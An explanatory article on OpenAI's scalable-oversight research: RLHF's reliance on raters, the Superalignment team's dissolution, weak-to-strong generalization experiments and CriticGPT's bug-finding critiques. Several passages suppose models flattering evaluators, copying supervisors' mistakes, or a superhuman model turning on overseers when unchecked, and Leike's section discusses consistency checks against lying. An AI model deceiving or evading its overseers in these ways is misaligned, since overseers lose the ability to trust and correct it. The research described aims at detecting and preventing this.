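# OpenAI's research on AI critics, legible solutions and weak-to-strong supervision after mid-2024

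## OpenAI's plan for supervising stronger AI, and the end of the team behind it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to help people judge AI output correctly when it is too hard or too long for them to check unaided. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this idea central to its safety plans in August 2022, and in July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to carry them out. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Three lines of the team's research were published within a few months of that date: weak-to-strong generalization (December 2023), in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels; CriticGPT (June 2024), a model that looks for bugs in another model's code; and prover–verifier training (July 2024), which makes a model's solutions easier to check. OpenAI has disclosed only part of what happened to this research afterward.

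### How human feedback trains a model

Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The raw model has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and it continues a text more readily than it follows an instruction. In the standard recipe, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these until it can imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each of many new requests, and raters mark which answer they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

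P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance approaches certainty as A's score rises further above B's. In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. People read few of the answers at this stage because the reward model's scores replace their judgments.

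*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by OpenAI's Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 with this method. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred the result to a model 100 times its size that hadn't had the extra training.

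All of this depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. Suppose someone asks for a short program that averages a list of numbers. Answer A first checks whether the list is empty. Answer B skips the check and crashes on an empty list, but it has tidy comments and a confident explanation. Three of ten raters notice the crash and choose A, while the other seven miss it and choose B. The reward model fits these votes best by scoring B above A by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards polished programs that skip the check. Ten thousand more votes from similar raters would only make the wrong score more precise. If the same raters had an assistant that pointed out the crash, and eight of ten chose A, the gap would be ln(8/2), or about 1.39, in A's favour, and the same training would teach the model to include the check.

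Leike, Schulman and Wu called this dependence RLHF's "fundamental limitation". They wrote that most requests OpenAI's customers sent in 2022 were easy enough for people to judge, but that later models would take on work that people judge badly, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model trained on such judgements might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

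### The plan of 2022 and 2023

Their answer had three parts: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate, and finally train models to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. They did not expect training on human feedback to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. The other two parts would build on it.

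For the second part OpenAI relied mainly on recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on tasks that people can judge help people to judge harder ones. Leike had worked on it and on RLHF for four years at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). OpenAI already had some small demonstrations. One model summarised books chapter by chapter, so that a person who had not read the book could judge a summary of the whole. Another browsed the web and supplied quotations and links to support its factual answers. A third wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average than people without them. The gain held even when the researchers had people write wrong but plausible summaries. That is a stronger test, because evaluators most need help when an answer is designed to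 look right. Summaries are still a mild case, though, because a patient reader can check one against its source without help.

The third and most ambitious part was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour to it. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and did not plan to find one itself. Leike argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that building such a system was a more modest goal than solving every alignment problem, because it only had to be capable enough to make more progress than its makers could.

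The argument depends on the premise that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help. If so, a few people with good AI assistants can direct a large amount of automated work. Otherwise, people end up approving research whose errors they cannot see, like the seven raters in the example above, and the mistakes carry over into each generation of models. Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged several risks. AI assistance could amplify the assistant's subtle biases. The hardest problems might be unrelated to the training signal. And the least capable model that could really help with alignment might already be dangerous if poorly aligned, in which case the help would come too late.

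In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, started a team to carry out the plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. As in the earlier plan, the team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing to multiply its work. The new plan kept scalable oversight and added the study of generalization, meaning how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks that they cannot. The weak-to-strong experiments came out of that interest. The plan also included automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, two areas in which OpenAI had admitted in 2022 that it was investing too little. Finally, the team would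 deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow if the company secured more later. Leike and Sutskever called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" on superintelligence alignment and said they expected many teams to contribute.

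### May 2024

The team lasted ten months. On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. As a board member, he had voted in November 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, then said he regretted it, and he had largely disappeared from public view after Altman's return. Leike resigned shortly afterwards, and his last day was Thursday, CNN (2024) reported. On Friday he wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected his messages, lists the subjects on which he wanted the company to spend far more effort, including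 security, monitoring, robustness to attack and alignment.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (2024) reported the end of the team the same day. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit. Schulman would become the scientific lead for alignment work, and Jakub Pachocki would replace Sutskever as chief scientist. The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people.

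Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's statement that the integration had begun "weeks ago", before the events of that week. Staff could still have learned of the dissolution only after Leike resigned, as reported, because a company can move people and projects before it abolishes a team. The statement does not show whether the leaders left partly because the team was already being broken up.

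Leike's most concrete complaint was about computing power. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, which left the team without the one leader who had the standing to argue for it. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

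It is harder to tell whether the company broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for ten months and still been on schedule, because the deadline was July 2027.

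Five US senators asked Altman in a letter that summer whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and if not, what share it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Altman posted on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The company's formal reply, from its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, also said it would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported.

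The 2023 announcement only partly supports Altman's version. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the computing power was never meant for the Superalignment team alone. But the announcement assigned the 20% to aligning superintelligence, and it described the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" also covers those existing efforts, which makes the promise much easier to keep. There is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, since several sources agree and its leader complained publicly. The evidence that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise is weaker because those terms were so loose.

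Departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left in August. Wu and Schulman were among those who had gone, Schulman less than four months after OpenAI named him to lead alignment. By then the three people who wrote the 2022 plan had left the company, as had the two who wrote the 2023 plan.

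### What outsiders can tell

A company can lose a team and keep its methods, or keep a team and drop them. Public evidence on whether OpenAI went on with a line of research comes in four grades:

- OpenAI says that a method is in use. This is first-hand, but companies seldom describe a training method fully, and outsiders usually cannot check the description.
- Later work cites the method or shares its authors. This shows that the idea lived on in research, perhaps at another company, and does not show that anyone trained a product with it.
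- The press reports it. The value depends on how many sources a reporter has and how close they stood to the work, and a well-sourced report can outweigh a shared author.
- Nobody has published anything.

A lack of publications does not prove that a line of research stopped. Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told Goldman that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so the work may have continued under another name. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could be published. This is one person's account, but commercial secrecy alone would also discourage OpenAI from disclosing its training methods, which competitors would like to copy.

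OpenAI's silence about a method is stronger evidence that it has dropped the method if it usually discloses the methods it uses. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% probability that OpenAI still uses a method, and assume that OpenAI never publicly mentions methods it has dropped. If OpenAI discloses half of the methods it uses, silence lowers the probability to 33%. If it discloses one in ten, silence lowers it only to 47%. OpenAI's silence may carry some weight, because the company committed in 2022 to sharing its alignment research openly when it was safe to do so, and in 2023 to sharing the results of the Superalignment effort broadly. However, the people who wrote those commitments have left.

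OpenAI later had a Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web called Superalignment's successor, but disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

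## Weak-to-strong generalization: what the team had shown by May 2024

The Superalignment team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), on 14 December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the team. Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgements a model learns from. The paper takes up generalization, the newer strand of the 2023 plan, and reports experiments on what a strong model learns when those judgements stay poor. Collin Burns, a researcher on the team, had proposed the idea. OpenAI released the code and, in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman models.

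Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so the team ran a scaled-down experiment in which a small model stood in for the human supervisors and a large model for the future superhuman one. If the large model only learned to copy the small one, people who train a superhuman model on their own judgements should expect human-level behaviour with human mistakes. If the large model did better than its supervisor, people would have some hope of getting more out of a model than they could check.

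Training rewards the large model for matching the small one's labels, errors included, so the obvious prediction is that it will copy the errors. It might do better because it has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has most of what it needs to tell whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to indicate which skill to use, without teaching it. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. Most of its labels still match the distinction the large model already draws between pleased and displeased reviewers. Reproducing the small model's mistakes on sarcasm would fit the labels better, but the large model would have to learn those mistakes from scratch.

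### The experiment

For each task, the team went through four steps:

1. Split the labelled data in half, and fine-tune a small model on the first half with the correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the second half. It makes mistakes, and on most tasks it gives a probability instead of a bare yes or no.
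3. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score is the "strong ceiling", an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

All the models in the main experiments came from the GPT-4 family, before any training as assistants. "GPT-2-level" in the paper therefore means a small relative of GPT-4, not GPT-2 itself. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. The researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which lowers the risk that they tuned the methods to the final tests.

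They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 for a student that does no better than its supervisor and 1, or 100%, for a student that matches the ceiling. In a side experiment with image classifiers, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model that identified 56.6% of images correctly. A much better vision model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones. Its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A less capable student reached 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at about 58%. A less accurate model can have a higher PGR because PGR measures how much of a model's ability the supervision brings out.

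### Language tasks and chess

The 22 language tasks came from public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 students with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap, and PGR stayed above 20% even with the largest size differences between student and supervisor. PGR also rose with student size. If that trend continued, the same human supervisors would bring out a larger share of each new model generation's ability.

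The pattern reversed on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the models had to name the best move. PGR passed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning.

Bootstrapping, an older idea in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, did help on chess. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of flattening out. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks, which had less to gain because a wide gap in size between supervisor and student did not hurt them.

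### Reward modelling

The task closest to RLHF gave the worst results. It used the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. A small model learned from half of them to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, then labelled the other half, and the large model learned from those labels. The large model usually recovered about 10% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. If a supervisor agreed with the raters 62% of the time and the ceiling were 70%, recovering 10% of the gap would put the large model at 62.8%.

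Bootstrapping did not help here, but first training the large model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations did. The researchers mixed good and bad answers together and removed the ratings, so the model only became familiar with the material. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model prepared the same way. People or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the text may have contained a little of the information that the supervisor was supposed to lack. The researchers reached a PGR of 30–40% only by also stopping training when the student scored best against the true labels. They called this cheating, because nobody supervising a superhuman model would have true labels.

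It is unclear why reward modelling went so badly. The paper conjectures that models don't learn from ordinary text which of two answers a rater would prefer as clearly as they learn whether a review is favourable. The experiments also left out the last stage of RLHF, in which another model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That stage is a harder test of a reward model than measuring its accuracy, because training favours high-scoring answers, including those that score well by mistake.

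The first version of the paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. The conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), softened this to "may scale poorly". In a talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the week the paper was released, Burns said that reward modelling was "arguably what we care about even more" than the language tasks, and that the team did not yet know how to make the method work for reward modelling.

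### The confidence loss

The team's most successful method, the auxiliary confidence loss, changes what the student trains on. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Plain fine-tuning uses only the distance between the student's answer and the supervisor's label. The new loss adds a second term:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and h(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. The formula has the same effect as training on a blended label, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x).

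If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer changes little. This protects the student's correct answers from bad labels, but it also protects its mistakes. The loss should therefore help most when the student is far more capable than its supervisor, as Burns and colleagues found. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

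The loss's weight α starts at zero and climbs over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the supervisor's labels dominate at the start. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of the questions in each batch count as "yes". This assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. Such a threshold suits questions with a few fixed answers and does not carry over easily to open-ended writing. OpenAI acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

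The researchers also tried several standard ways of limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model, losses designed for unreliable labels, and rephrased copies of the questions, but none of these beat plain fine-tuning. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The team had not tuned each method carefully, so these results are only weak evidence against the methods that failed. The team presented the successful methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

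### Why the results may be too good

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both could make the results look better than they should.

A superhuman model may be much better at copying its supervisors' mistakes than the students in these experiments were. GPT-4's original training gave it no practice at predicting the mistakes of smaller models, and larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing, so they should predict human mistakes very well. Copying was already a problem in the experiments. When the gap in size was large, a student often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the ideal moment would have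 added 15 points to performance gap recovered (PGR). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 theory paper, also advises against training too long on weak labels.

The team tested an extreme case by including the supervisor's answer in every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss.

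What a student learns depends on the kind of errors in its labels as well as their number. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. Human errors often follow a pattern too. The seven raters in the earlier example all preferred a tidy program that crashes, for the same reason, and a model could easily learn to predict that mistake.

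The other difference is that the original training data may already contain the answers. GPT-4's training text very probably included science questions much like those in one of the datasets, with human-level answers. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level, and those may be harder to draw out. The image experiment was partly meant to address this concern. Its student models had learned from unlabeled pictures, so they could not have seen the answers, and they still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap. That is evidence against the strongest form of the concern, though it comes from a single task that people are good at.

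A commenter in a forum thread about the paper doubted the analogy. If people could not understand what a superhuman model was doing, the commenter argued, they would know that their ratings were close to random and would stop collecting them. It would be better to train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can judge, then simply ask it to do a good job and hurt no one. This objection is reasonable for behaviour that nobody understands at all, but it has less force when raters understand enough to feel sure and are still wrong, as the seven raters were. The proposal also depends on generalization, since it assumes that a model that follows instructions on easy tasks will follow them on hard ones.

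### The replication on open models

OpenAI's experiments used private models and, for reward modelling, private data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that works on openly available models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. EleutherAI used 25 datasets, most of them the same as OpenAI's. Every model was nearly perfect on four of them, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

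The group then tried to improve on plain weak-to-strong training and mostly failed:

- It had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- It trained simple classifiers on the large model's internal activations and used their predictions directly, or as new labels, or to throw out the 10% of examples on which they disagreed most with the supervisor. All of these did poorly compared with plain training.
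- It tried two other loss functions, one that penalised unsure answers and one that skipped the questions on which the student was already confident. Neither was convincingly better.

The confidence loss did better than the plain loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's chart, and the confidence loss had made little difference for OpenAI in that region too.

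EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Its experiments don't show whether this is true or whether the right method has yet to be found. The replication confirms OpenAI's strongest finding, that students outperform their supervisors on language tasks, but it did not test reward modelling, where OpenAI's results were weakest.

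The group also pointed out that even if a model generalizes as its supervisors intended, confirming this takes a more reliable signal than the supervision itself. An audience member at Burns's talk had asked about the same problem. Burns answered that researchers might estimate how far to trust a result by checking how many different ways of generalizing fit the same labels. If several fit and give very different answers, the result deserves little trust. He described this as mostly future work.

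### Leike's plan to combine the two approaches

Leike proposed using weak-to-strong generalization together with scalable oversight. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he wrote that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but that he expected to need both. In the most direct combination, people compare answers with the help of AI assistants, and the most powerful model available is then trained on those comparisons as a reward model, using the best weak-to-strong technique.

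The earlier example shows why the two might fit together. A student trained on the unaided raters' labels would have to go against most of its training data to learn the right behavior. If the assistant helped the raters, only two labels in ten would be wrong, and overcoming that many errors is closer to what the language experiments showed to be possible.

Leike also suggested that developers could use scalable oversight wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it, and rely on generalization elsewhere. Or they could use one approach to check the other, for instance by training a model with scalable oversight and then evaluating it with a reward model trained on human labels with a weak-to-strong technique.

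He was wary of relying on generalization alone. On tasks that nobody can check, he wrote, developers would be taking a "leap of faith", and a superhuman model would probably know when they were taking it and could naturally choose that moment to turn on them. He proposed combining many consistency checks. A model's answers should agree with its own critiques, with its answers to the same question in other words, with copies of itself trained on human labels, and with what researchers can read from its internal workings. Each check makes lying harder, and enough of them might require more skill at lying than the model has. The argument depends on the checks being reasonably independent, because otherwise a lie that gets past one could get past them all.

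Leike wanted to align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, each a factor of ten in effective training compute, though he called this target a rough educated guess. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four, and another one or two might come from the fact that judging is easier than producing. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the rest.

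The reward model is the weak point of the plan. Many of Leike's combinations need a strong reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods, but those methods recovered about 10% of the gap on reward modelling. He also noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a model holds up when another model is trained against its scores. Better labels from assisted raters might have improved the result, but the team had not published a test of that by May 2024.

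Ansh gave a practical reason for the missing test in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, an independent essay that argued for treating the two approaches as one field. Oversight methods need a supervisor that can at least follow instructions and use the help it gets, and a GPT-2-level model cannot. Generalization experiments are most informative when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. Models at the time were only just good enough for oversight methods, so researchers could not yet have both a wide gap and a competent supervisor in one experiment. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a later forum post, went further and described the weak-to-strong set-up as a model of the oversight problem on which researchers can test methods, not a method itself. The team's work on oversight used human supervisors instead, and gave them a model that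 looked for mistakes.

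## CriticGPT: a model trained to find bugs in another model's code (June 2024)

On 27 June 2024, six weeks after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI published the team's work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT is a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes out the problems it finds in the answer. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate answers for RLHF judge code better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained the critic with RLHF too, using people's ratings of critiques.

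### The summary critic of 2022

The method grew out of the model that criticised its own summaries, which OpenAI had counted among its early successes in 2022. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected more than 6,000 summaries, each of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The summaries covered over 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. People wrote summaries, criticised summaries that a model had written, and judged whether the model's criticisms were valid. A single model then learned all three tasks by imitating people.

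In the main experiment, six people looked for flaws in summaries of the same passage, each under a different condition. The summary was written by the model, by an honest writer, or by a writer who had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, and the reader either worked alone or saw eight critiques by the model. Readers who saw critiques found 50% more flaws, the gain OpenAI cited in its 2022 plan. That figure could be misleading if readers simply accepted whatever the model suggested. The deliberately flawed summaries were a check on this, because their writers had recorded what they hid. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged a similar share of the readers' criticisms valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without.

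The critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 and raised the share in which readers found any flaw from 54% to 78%. A reward model trained on the ratings made with critiques would therefore have learned a stricter standard.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain every flaw it detects. They had the model write two summaries and chose the better one by two methods. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary was flawed. The second used the model's critiques, which people rated for severity. The yes-or-no judgements led to better choices than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The model may have detected problems that it could not or did not put into words. It may also have used clues unrelated to any specific flaw, such as the writing style of a careless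 summariser.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledged that its task was easy, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Its model also learned by imitation, which made it unlikely to produce a criticism that no human rater would have thought of. CriticGPT moved to code and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning.

### An example: the /safedir check

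CriticGPT's output is a list of comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. In the main example that McAleese and colleagues give, someone asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function turns the requested path into a full path, then runs this test on it:

`absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir)`

The test checks whether the full path begins with the text `/safedir`. This stops the common trick of requesting `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where the two dots mean "go up one level" and the full path is `/etc/passwd`. But the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which is in a different directory, because that path also begins with `/safedir`.

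CriticGPT quoted the line and wrote that users could get around it "by naming directories similarly" or with symlinks, which are directory entries that point to files elsewhere. It suggested using `os.path.commonpath`, which returns the leading directories that two paths share. `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` and `/safedir` share only the top-level directory `/`, so a test using this function would reject the file. It would still allow a symlink inside `/safedir` that points outside, because the code doesn't follow links before running the test. Blocking such symlinks would take the "more robust method" that CriticGPT mentioned as an alternative but did not describe.

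A rater who doesn't know about this weakness could easily give the original function full marks. With the comment, the rater needs to try only one path to confirm the bug. The general argument for critics is that checking a reported bug is usually easier than finding it.

CriticGPT's other comments on the same function were worse. It complained that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT overstated how serious these issues were.

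### Planting bugs

To train a critic with RLHF, people have to judge which of several critiques is best, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. Leike (2023) described this problem in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He wanted test tasks that came from real use and were too hard for people to judge unaided, but still had known answers. William Saunders, who worked on the summary critic, had suggested putting a flaw into a real answer and testing whether people with AI help could find it. An audience member objected that people or models might learn to spot signs of the editing instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that the planted flaws would need to look natural and said it was an open question how much of a problem this would be.

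For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to plant the flaws, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. The process went like this:

1. A contractor took a real question and ChatGPT's Python answer and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to make the bug harder to find.
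3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained trivial complaints ("nitpicks") or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall scores.
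5. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In one illustration, the contractor edits a function that returns a list of *n* empty lists, replacing `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with the shorter `[[]] * n`. Both versions print the same result, but the second contains the same list *n* times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. A quick test would miss this bug, which would appear only when someone changed one of the lists.

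The test in step 2 removed only bugs that the critic caught reliably. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each try, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − p³. A bug that it catches half the time passes the test 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. The researchers did not apply the test strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one twice during the project. Much of the training data therefore consists of bugs that an early CriticGPT sometimes missed.

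The planted bug gives raters a known error to check critiques against. Without one, they may be unable to verify an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique missed the worst problem, and can end up ranking critiques by style. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

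Raters were not neutral even with an answer key, as contractors usually scored their own description of the bug higher than an independent rater did. The reward model also learned from ratings of overall quality, which covers conciseness and style as well as whether the critique found the bug.

The researchers tested the audience member's objection by training classifiers to tell code with planted bugs from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, and accuracy improved smoothly with size, so the bugs left no obvious trace. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found models that seemed to know more than their critiques revealed, but these critics found bugs that the classifier missed. McAleese and colleagues concluded that classifiers like this were a poor measure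 of what a model knows.

### Trading bugs found against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial claim. This is a trade-off between recall, the share of real problems that the critic reports, and precision, the share of reported problems that are real. Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic with high precision, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

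The researchers therefore added a search, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the critic is used. The critic starts a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and the search can force it to quote another passage when it would otherwise have stopped. It goes through four rounds:

- In the first round, the critic writes four critiques, each of which has to start by highlighting a passage.
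- The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
- In each of the next three rounds, the critic extends each of the two surviving critiques in four different ways, again starting with a new highlighted passage. The search keeps the best two of the eight results.

This gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques for each piece of code. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

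The length modifier sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. Suppose the search has found a critique with two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, one with four highlights and a score of 0.7, and one with six highlights and a score of −0.2. With a modifier of 0, the search selects the two-highlight critique. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.0, so it selects the four-highlight critique. With a modifier of 0.5, the totals are 2.0, 2.7 and 2.8, so it selects the six-highlight critique, even though that one has the lowest reward score.

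Changing the modifier moves the critic along the trade-off without new training. The researchers used a middle setting for most tests, which produced an average of four highlighted passages per critique. They did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have meant collecting separate human ratings and training a separate model for each one, which they considered too expensive.

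### How many bugs people and models found

McAleese and colleagues compared the critics with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they turned down only 4% of the tasks.

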